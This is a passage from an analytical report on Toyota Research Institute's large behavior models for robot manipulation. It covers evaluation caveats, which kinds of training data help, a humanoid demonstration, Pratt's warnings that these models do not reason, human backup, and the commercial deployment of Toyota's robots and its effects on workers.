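The likely cause was idle time at the start of some demonstrations, recorded before the operator moved. The researchers had cut these pauses from the data for the simulated baselines and for finetuning, but not from the pretraining data. When they cut the pauses from the pretraining data too, the robot started promptly, but the LBM without finetuning did the wrong task more often. Their explanation is that several simulated tasks start from the same scene, and the pauses had given the network extra training in using the instruction to tell those tasks apart.

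After the tests, the researchers also found a bug in the training software. The software rescales movements so that typical values lie between −1 and 1, using a separate range for each source of data. It sometimes applied the range from the wrong source, which gave the network distorted numbers. Repeating the real-robot tests would have cost too much, so the researchers tested a corrected LBM in simulation, without finetuning. It performed about the same as the original in normal conditions and better under distribution shift. The published results therefore probably understate how robust the LBM was without finetuning. This check does not show how the bug affected the finetuned LBMs.

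Barreiros and colleagues later published the study in *Science Robotics*. The outcomes of the individual rollouts are in *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models* (2026), so anyone can redo the statistics.

### Which other data help

Barreiros and colleagues suspected that the LBM did the wrong task partly because its text encoder was small. Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, built a VLA on PaliGemma 2, a larger model that already handled images and text. They trained 89 versions to find out what to add to TRI's robot demonstrations, and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real rollouts. They tried five kinds of additional data:

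- images with questions and answers, for instance about where an object is
- written descriptions of what the robot is doing at each moment in a demonstration
- demonstrations from other types of robots
- videos of people handling objects
- robot movements converted into tokens.

Various image-and-text data and demonstrations from other robots helped the policies follow instructions, perform new tasks and handle distribution shift better. Combining the useful kinds of data helped more than using any one alone. Action tokens had no measurable benefit.

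Training only on robot data made the underlying model worse at understanding images and text. Adding the useful data restored that ability. Lin and colleagues also had some policies write out an intermediate description, such as the next movement, before acting, but this did not improve results in simulation.

These findings widen Pratt's claim. Other robot tasks can help a robot learn, but so can material that contains no robot actions.

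### LBMs on a humanoid

TRI's tests used pairs of arms fixed at a table. In October 2024, TRI agreed to put LBMs on Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas. In Boston Dynamics' *New Joint Research Agreement Combines World-Leading Teams in Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Pratt called the opportunity "game-changing" for both organizations. The partners promised "rigorous hardware and simulation evaluation" in the same announcement.

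The first public result was a video in August 2025. In it, Atlas takes parts of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, from a cart. It folds the legs and puts them on a shelf, puts other parts in a bin, then turns around and empties a second bin. It steps, squats and bends as it works. One policy performs the whole sequence, with a new written instruction for each of the three stages. Researchers interfere by closing the lid of a box and sliding the box across the floor, and Atlas adjusts.

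The LBM chooses where Atlas's hands and feet should go. Boston Dynamics explains that the policy uses the same interface as a human operator, whose commands pass through conventional control software that keeps Atlas balanced. The LBM's control is therefore less direct than Toyota Research Institute (2025) implied when it wrote that the model had "direct control of the entire robot".

Early versions of the policy could not recover when a part fell or a lid closed. The team recorded demonstrations of people recovering from these problems and retrained the policy without changing the algorithm. This supports the claim that they could add skills without new code. But because these recoveries were demonstrated, the ones in the video are not evidence that Atlas can handle problems nobody has demonstrated.

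The video shows that an LBM can do this work on a humanoid, but not how often. It is uncut, but it could still be the best of several takes. A policy that works 30% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Neither organization gave a success rate or a number of attempts with the video. They also didn't compare the policy with one trained only on the Spot task, so the demonstration doesn't show how much the other tasks contributed.

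### Is robot data really so scarce?

Researchers estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text for training language models, but nothing comparable exists for robots (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*).

Tedrake, who was starting his own robotics company by 2026, told Automated that this comparison is misleading. Developers can start with a model that has already learned a great deal about the world from the internet, so they don't have to teach it everything from robot data. He said a current video model does "a pretty good job" when given a picture of a robot and asked for a video of it doing a dexterous task. Developers then have to teach the model to output robot movements instead of pictures. This step, which he calls "building a bridge", should take far less data than learning common sense from scratch.

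Lin and colleagues' results partly support Tedrake, since image-and-text data did help their robots. But they also found that robot training can damage the knowledge it is supposed to build on. They attribute the limits of current LBMs largely to the small amount of robot data, the explanation he wants to reframe.

Video also leaves out some of the information a robot needs, such as how hard a hand pushes while turning an egg beater. The operator who couldn't beat eggs without force feedback presumably knew how an egg beater works, so common sense and camera images were not enough even for a person. For tasks like that, turning general knowledge into robot actions may be the hard part.

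Tedrake accepts that more robot data would help. He expects much of it to come from robots at work, as better robots lead to more deployments and so to more data, but he says the field still has to "earn" those deployments. His argument is a convincing reason not to measure robot data against all the text on the internet, though it leaves open how many hours of demonstrations a reliable robot would need.

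### What became of the 1,000 skills

In 2023, Toyota Research Institute set a target of 1,000 skills by the end of 2024. The nearest published figure is the 532 tasks in the 2025 study. Forty of these appear twice, once in simulation and once on real robots, so at most 492 are different. People taught 362 of the 532 by teleoperating real robots, with an average of 1.3 hours and 127 demonstrations per task. That average time is consistent with the hour or two per skill reported in 2023.

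The outside recordings cover another 924 tasks, according to Lin and colleagues. Adding them would take the total past 1,000, but other laboratories had taught those tasks to their own robots. TRI may also have taught skills that it left out of the study. The published figures show that by mid-2025 TRI had reached the "hundreds" it had promised for the end of 2023, but they don't show that it reached 1,000.

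The number of training tasks is also a poor measure of what a robot can do reliably. Barreiros and colleagues tested only eight tasks on real robots, only three of them from the pretraining data. One of those three was moving the kiwi, and the LBM succeeded in one attempt out of five without finetuning.

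## Pratt's 2026 warnings and the move into factories

In an IEEE Spectrum interview on 2 April 2026, Pratt praised the use of diffusion in robots but warned that LBMs do not reason. More training might fix an LBM that fails to move a kiwi four times out of five, but he thinks more training of the same kind won't enable it to reason.

He borrows two terms from psychology. "System one" is fast pattern matching, such as recognizing a face or catching a ball. "System two" is slow reasoning, in which a person imagines what different actions would lead to and then picks one. His argument has three premises:

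1. LBMs are system one. They match what the robot senses to what a teacher did in similar situations.
2. Dependable work in the open world, where nobody has fixed in advance what the robot will meet, needs system two.
3. Fixing the failures of a system-one policy one at a time does not turn it into system two.

Pratt concludes that robots need either people to supervise them or world models, which predict what will happen if the robot takes a given action.

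Suppose a robot has learned to put plates in a cupboard, and a chair is now blocking the door. A robot that only matches patterns may pull the door into the chair again and again, because its teachers opened the door when they saw the cupboard. A robot with a world model could predict that the door will hit the chair, compare this with moving the chair first, and choose to move the chair even if nobody had demonstrated it.

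*The architect of the DARPA Robotics Challenge On Humanoids* gives the magazine's headline as "Gill Pratt Says Humanoid Robots' Moment Is Finally Here". TRI put more weight on the warnings. Its *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up* summarizes the interview in one sentence, which lists reasoning, limited data and hype as remaining obstacles.

### Does an LBM only match patterns?

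Pratt had sounded more confident six months earlier. In October 2025 he told Automotive News that the AI "understands how to combine different aspects of the skill that we taught it", and that it can therefore handle situations unlike any it was trained on. The remark appears in Toyota Research Institute's *Toyota joins race for humanoid robot workers*.

The two statements are compatible if "understands" only means that the policy can blend movements it has learned. TRI's 2025 tests support roughly that much, since pretraining helped robots cope with new lighting, camera positions and textures. But those changes affected only the robot's view of the scene, and the right movements stayed much the same. The blocked cupboard requires a different plan, which TRI did not test for. "Understands" is therefore too strong a word for what the tests showed, and the first premise describes current LBMs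 better than Pratt's earlier remark does.

### Can better pattern matching be enough?

The third premise involves arithmetic as well as psychology. If 1,000 unusual situations each come up once in 10,000 attempts, together they cause 10% of attempts to fail. If each new set of demonstrations fixes only one situation, it lowers the failure rate by 0.01 percentage points, and getting the rate down to 1% takes 900 sets. Boston Dynamics and TRI fixed Atlas's trouble with dropped parts and closed lids by adding demonstrations of those problems, a method that works well for a few common failures but badly for many rare ones.

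This argument depends on each fix covering only one situation. If learning to recover from one kind of slip also helps with fifty others, robots will need far fewer fixes, and broad training is supposed to have this effect. Tedrake is more hopeful than Pratt about this. "I don't think we've seen the limits of scaling yet," he told Automated, although he acknowledged that progress might stall at some point.

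Walking gives Tedrake a good precedent. Researchers train a walking policy in simulation on stairs, bumps and a handful of other surfaces, while randomly varying the simulation, and the policy can then walk a real robot over almost anything. Tedrake says nobody expected this to be so easy. The policy doesn't deliberate about each step, so this is a case of system one learning to handle an open world.

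Handling objects may be harder to learn this way than walking. The ground under a walking robot mostly stays put, but a simulated kitchen has to get roughly right how thousands of objects bend, spill, stick and break. Learning to walk well also doesn't teach a robot where to go. Similarly, many household failures happen because the robot makes a competent movement that doesn't suit the situation.

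Language models offer a different precedent. They began by predicting the next word, which looks like system one, and later learned to work through problems in writing before answering. Developers taught them to do this by rewarding correct answers and giving them time to work, instead of only adding more text to copy. So a network trained to match patterns can learn to reason, but it needs a different kind of training. Pratt is probably right that patching failures won't be enough, but that doesn't mean robot developers will have to replace LBMs.

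### What a world model has to learn

A robot with a world model can propose several actions, predict the outcome of each, score the outcomes and carry out the best action. But demonstrations alone may not teach it what would happen if it took actions that weren't demonstrated, as Chi and colleagues' linear example hinted.

Suppose a gripper is 10 cm from its target and the teacher always commands a move of half the remaining distance. Each recording shows the distance halving. At least two physical rules would explain this equally well:

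| How the gripper behaves | Distance left after the teacher's 5 cm command | Distance left after a 10 cm command |
|---|---|---|
| It moves exactly as far as commanded | 10 − 5 = 5 cm | 10 − 10 = 0 cm |
| It drifts a fifth of the way by itself and moves 60% as far as commanded | 8 − 3 = 5 cm | 8 − 6 = 2 cm |

The recordings don't show which rule is true, because the teacher never tried the 10 cm command. A useful world model therefore needs data in which people or robots do things differently, and sometimes badly. Ordinary video may help, since it includes plenty of spills and dropped plates. A model trained only on expert demonstrations might predict success whatever the robot does.

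Several companies are now building robots along these lines. Rhoda AI (2026) came out of stealth in March with $450 million and a system called FutureVision, which controls robots by predicting video. The company says it designed the system for real-world conditions beyond controlled laboratory demonstrations, and its funding shows that investors believe in that goal. Evidence for Pratt's remedy, however, would have to come from a comparison like TRI's, in which a video-predicting policy and an ordinary LBM learn from the same demonstrations and are then tested in situations new to both.

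Other models plan in words. In Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics*, engineers gave Google's Gemini Robotics basic tools for operating Spot. The model read handwritten tasks from a whiteboard, such as putting the shoes by the front door on the rack, and chose which actions to take and in what order, without having been told the tasks beforehand. This is closer to system two than anything in TRI's tests. But the engineers had to explain that Spot's front cameras sit too low to photograph things on raised surfaces, and small changes in their wording noticeably improved the results. A robot that could reliably imagine outcomes should have needed less of this help. The demonstration also includes no success rate, and it shows planning with ready-made actions rather than dexterity.

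Adding a planning step doesn't always help either. When Lin and colleagues had policies write out an intermediate description before acting, the policies did no better in simulation. World models are still worth pursuing, but none of these results shows that they make robots dependable.

### Calling a person for help

Pratt's other remedy, which is available now, is to have a robot call a person when it gets stuck, as driverless cars do. When a driverless taxi can't interpret a road closure, it can contact a remote worker, who answers a question or suggests a route while the car still does the driving. The person supplies system two only when the robot's system one isn't enough.

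For this to work, the robot has to notice that it is stuck. A timer could detect the repeated grasping and endless shirt-adjusting of the 2023 tests, but not a robot smoothly pouring sauce beside the pizza, because its movement looks normal. To recognize that mistake, the robot would need some idea of what the result should have been, which is part of what Pratt says LBMs lack.

The robot also needs a safe way to wait until somebody answers. A car can usually pull over, but a robot holding a full pan over a flame can't safely freeze.

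The number of helpers also matters. Suppose each robot needs help 5% of the time. One person could in principle look after 20 robots, but only if no two ever needed help at once. With ten robots that get stuck independently, two or more need help at the same moment about 9% of the time. Halving each robot's need for help cuts that to about 2%, so modest improvements in the policy can greatly reduce waiting.

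Human backup also produces useful data, because when the helper takes over the controls, the rescue becomes a demonstration of a situation that the policy couldn't handle. Walden Robotics, the company Tedrake now runs, has built its strategy around this. In *Rapidly Deploying Useful General-Purpose Robots at Walden Robotics*, co-founder Gaidon (2026) contrasts this strategy with that of companies that want perfect autonomy before they deploy anything. He treats autonomy as a ratio that rises as robots do real work and people give them feedback, and he too compares this to autonomous driving.

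How high that ratio must be depends on what counts as "dependable" in Pratt's second premise. At the CES trade show in January 2017, he asked of self-driving cars, "how safe is safe enough?" He said that people tolerate many deaths caused by human drivers but expect machines to be much safer. Governments count crashes and miles driven, which provides a benchmark for cars, but nobody keeps comparable records of how often people drop plates or burn themselves while cooking.

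Pratt appears never to have set such a standard for learned robot behavior, which makes his second premise hard to test. A robot that does 100 tasks a day with a 99% success rate will fail about once a day. That may be acceptable if it drops socks but not if it drops knives, so pattern matching might be dependable enough for laundry long before it is for cooking.

### Pratt and Brooks on the hype

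Pratt said he hoped humanoids were near the "peak of inflated expectations". The phrase comes from the research firm Gartner, whose "hype cycle" describes how excitement about a new technology tends to rise too high, collapse into disappointment and then recover to a realistic level. If expectations peak soon, they will have less far to fall. Pratt also called for "damping", the engineering term for what makes a bouncing spring settle. Here it means smaller swings between enthusiasm and despair, so that funding doesn't vanish when robots fail to do what promoters promised.

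Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, had made a similar plea to The Robot Report. He wanted to reset expectations before they created a bubble. He thought it was a mistake to conclude from ChatGPT's success that humanoids would be ready next year, and he didn't expect them to be ready within ten years.

Rodney Brooks is even more sceptical. Some companies plan humanoids that can do people's manual jobs just as well for less money. Brooks says it is "pure fantasy thinking" to believe this will happen "any time within decades". But his September 2025 slides, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (Brooks, 2025), describe a golden age for robot deployments, because phones, electric scooters and smart appliances have made cameras, motors, batteries and processors cheap. His own company's warehouse robots run on wheels.

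Brooks also writes that making a robot work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than making it work at all, even after the first few dozen customers are satisfied, because it requires supply chains, installation and customer support. A perfect world model would not provide these.

Pratt and Brooks both distrust the hype, but Pratt worries mainly about reasoning and thinks human backup can make robots useful in the meantime. That is compatible with Brooks's forecast, which rules out robots that can directly replace a worker, because a robot that regularly calls for help can't do that. They differ more on how soon humanoids will matter.

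There was little sign of damping in the months after the interview. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reports that Tesla had begun producing its Optimus humanoid by late October, and that Elon Musk said shipments to customers could be ready in 2027. Production shows that a company can build humanoids, but not yet that they can do a job. Toyota, Pratt's employer, was also investing heavily.

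### Walden Robotics

TRI spun out Walden Robotics in January 2026, with Tedrake as chief executive. The company launched publicly on 15 July with $300 million in funding and a valuation of $1.1 billion. Toyota, two of its investment arms and Deviation Capital led the funding, according to The Robot Report's *Walden Robotics launches at $1.1B valuation for general-purpose robots* (2026).

Walden's robots have a humanoid torso and two arms on a wheeled base. Wheeled robots can slow down and stop more easily around people, which helps them meet existing factory safety rules, and they can carry bigger batteries and more computing power. Tedrake also said the robots have no legs because people on the factory floor "don't want them yet", according to The Next Web's *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and its factory humanoids have no legs*.

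The robots have worked at a Toyota plant in North America since February. They load and unload car parts, clean machinery and gather sets of parts for assembly, and one works eight-hour shifts beside human teams. Reports differ on when regular production began. The Next Web dates it to February, while Stevens (2026), in *Data centers to factory floors*, says the robots have worked full production shifts since May. The Robot Report describes a move from first pilot to production in under two months, which probably explains the difference. The pilot would have begun in February, production by April and full shifts in May.

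Working an eight-hour shift is stronger evidence than a video, which may show only a robot's best attempt. But neither The Robot Report nor The Next Web gives a failure rate, a working speed or a count of how often the robots ask for help, and a robot could complete a shift even if it needed help every five minutes. Toyota is both a main investor and the customer, so its willingness to host the robots is weaker evidence than an unrelated manufacturer's would be. Tedrake warned that "success is not assured" and that the business case and the cost per robot still have to work out.

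A factory is also an easier test of Pratt's argument than a home, because parts arrive in known shapes and trained workers are nearby. Success there would show that LBMs can be useful with human backup, but not whether they can work in a home without system two.

### Toyota's 400,000 robots

In September 2026, media reported that Toyota planned to deploy 400,000 robots from 2028, with 150,000 in its own plants and 250,000 in the plants of group companies and major suppliers. The total covers humanoids, other robots and replacements for existing equipment, as The Village Україна explains in *Toyota планує залучити 400 тисяч роботів для роботи на своїх заводах* (2026), though some coverage, such as Youd (2026), in *Toyota to deploy humanoid robots at its global plants from 2028*, presented the plan as a humanoid rollout. Toyota has not disclosed how many will be humanoid, and Blake (2026),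 in *Toyota Robot Rollout Targets 400,000 Units by 2028*, expects most to be conventional industrial robots.

Even so, the number is very large, since about 500,000 industrial robots work in all of Japan today, according to Ciupek (2026) in *400.000 neue Roboter*. Toyota and its group companies also plan to spend about 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) a year from 2028 on renovating and rebuilding factories, though not on robots alone.

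The plan's best-known robot is Eley, a humanoid on wheels with two-fingered grippers. Workers put on aids shaped like Eley's fingers and repeat a task while the robot learns by watching, according to 李 in *丰田计划在制造业务中部署40万台机器人，助力生产自动化*. At a demonstration in September, Eley folded T-shirts with near-perfect accuracy after two weeks and about 1,500 rounds of training. TRI's 2023 policy folded shirts 75% of the time after 284 demonstrations. The comparison is rough because the robots differ and the training methods may too, but it suggests that near-perfect accuracy can take much more than an afternoon of teaching.

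钛媒体's *丰田设立机器人部门* reports that Toyota announced a separate robotics division on 5 November and called it a key pillar of its future business. The division, Toyota Robotics, will use data from Toyota's factories to bring robots to market faster, according to *Toyota launches robotics unit, leveraging factory data* (Chiang, 2026).

It would be easy to read all this as Toyota adopting TRI's LBMs, but the known links are much narrower:

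| Robots | Builder | Known link to TRI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robots at a North American plant | Walden Robotics | Former TRI researchers lead the company, which now develops its own LBMs |
| Eley | Toyota | None published |
| The rest of the 400,000 | Toyota | None published |
| Seven Digit humanoids at a Canadian plant | Agility Robotics | None published; Agility is an outside supplier |

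The Canadian robots appear in Yahoo Finance's *Toyota Deploys 7 Humanoid Robots In A Canadian Factory*. Eley's finger-shaped aids resemble the Universal Manipulation Interface, a handheld gripper for recording demonstrations without a robot, which Walden lists among the research it builds on. But collecting data in a similar way doesn't show that Eley runs an LBM, let alone one from TRI. Only Walden's robots clearly continue TRI's work, and even they may not run a model that TRI trained.

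### What happens to the workers

TRI's promise to amplify people instead of replacing them was easier to keep when its robots worked in laboratories. In response to worries about jobs, Hiroki Nakajima, Toyota's executive vice president and chief technology officer, says the company wants robots to coexist with people, not replace them. Toyota also suggests that Eley's recordings could eventually help train new human employees.

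Walden's leaders make the same promise. In a video interview that Stevens reports, Gaidon said that the United States has half a million open machinist jobs, and that part of the work needs neither craft nor creativity. If a robot takes over that part in a plant that can't find enough staff, nobody loses a job. When one of Toyota's 400,000 robots replaces an older robot, it may not affect anyone's job.

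Other parts of the plan are harder to reconcile with the promise. Toyota wants to record the skills of its roughly 18,000 *takumi*, or master craftspeople, and share them among robots worldwide. Once a skill taught by a craftsperson in one plant is available to robots in another, the company needs fewer people to practice it. Human backup doesn't remove the problem, because if one person supervises ten robots that do the work of ten people, the robots have amplified that person, but the other nine need different work.

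Whether they get it depends on how much more Toyota produces, how many workers retire and whether it retrains the rest. Blake notes that Toyota has not published how it will divide jobs between people and robots, or how it expects the plan to affect its workforce over the long term. Nakajima's statement is therefore an intention, with no staffing figure to check it against later.
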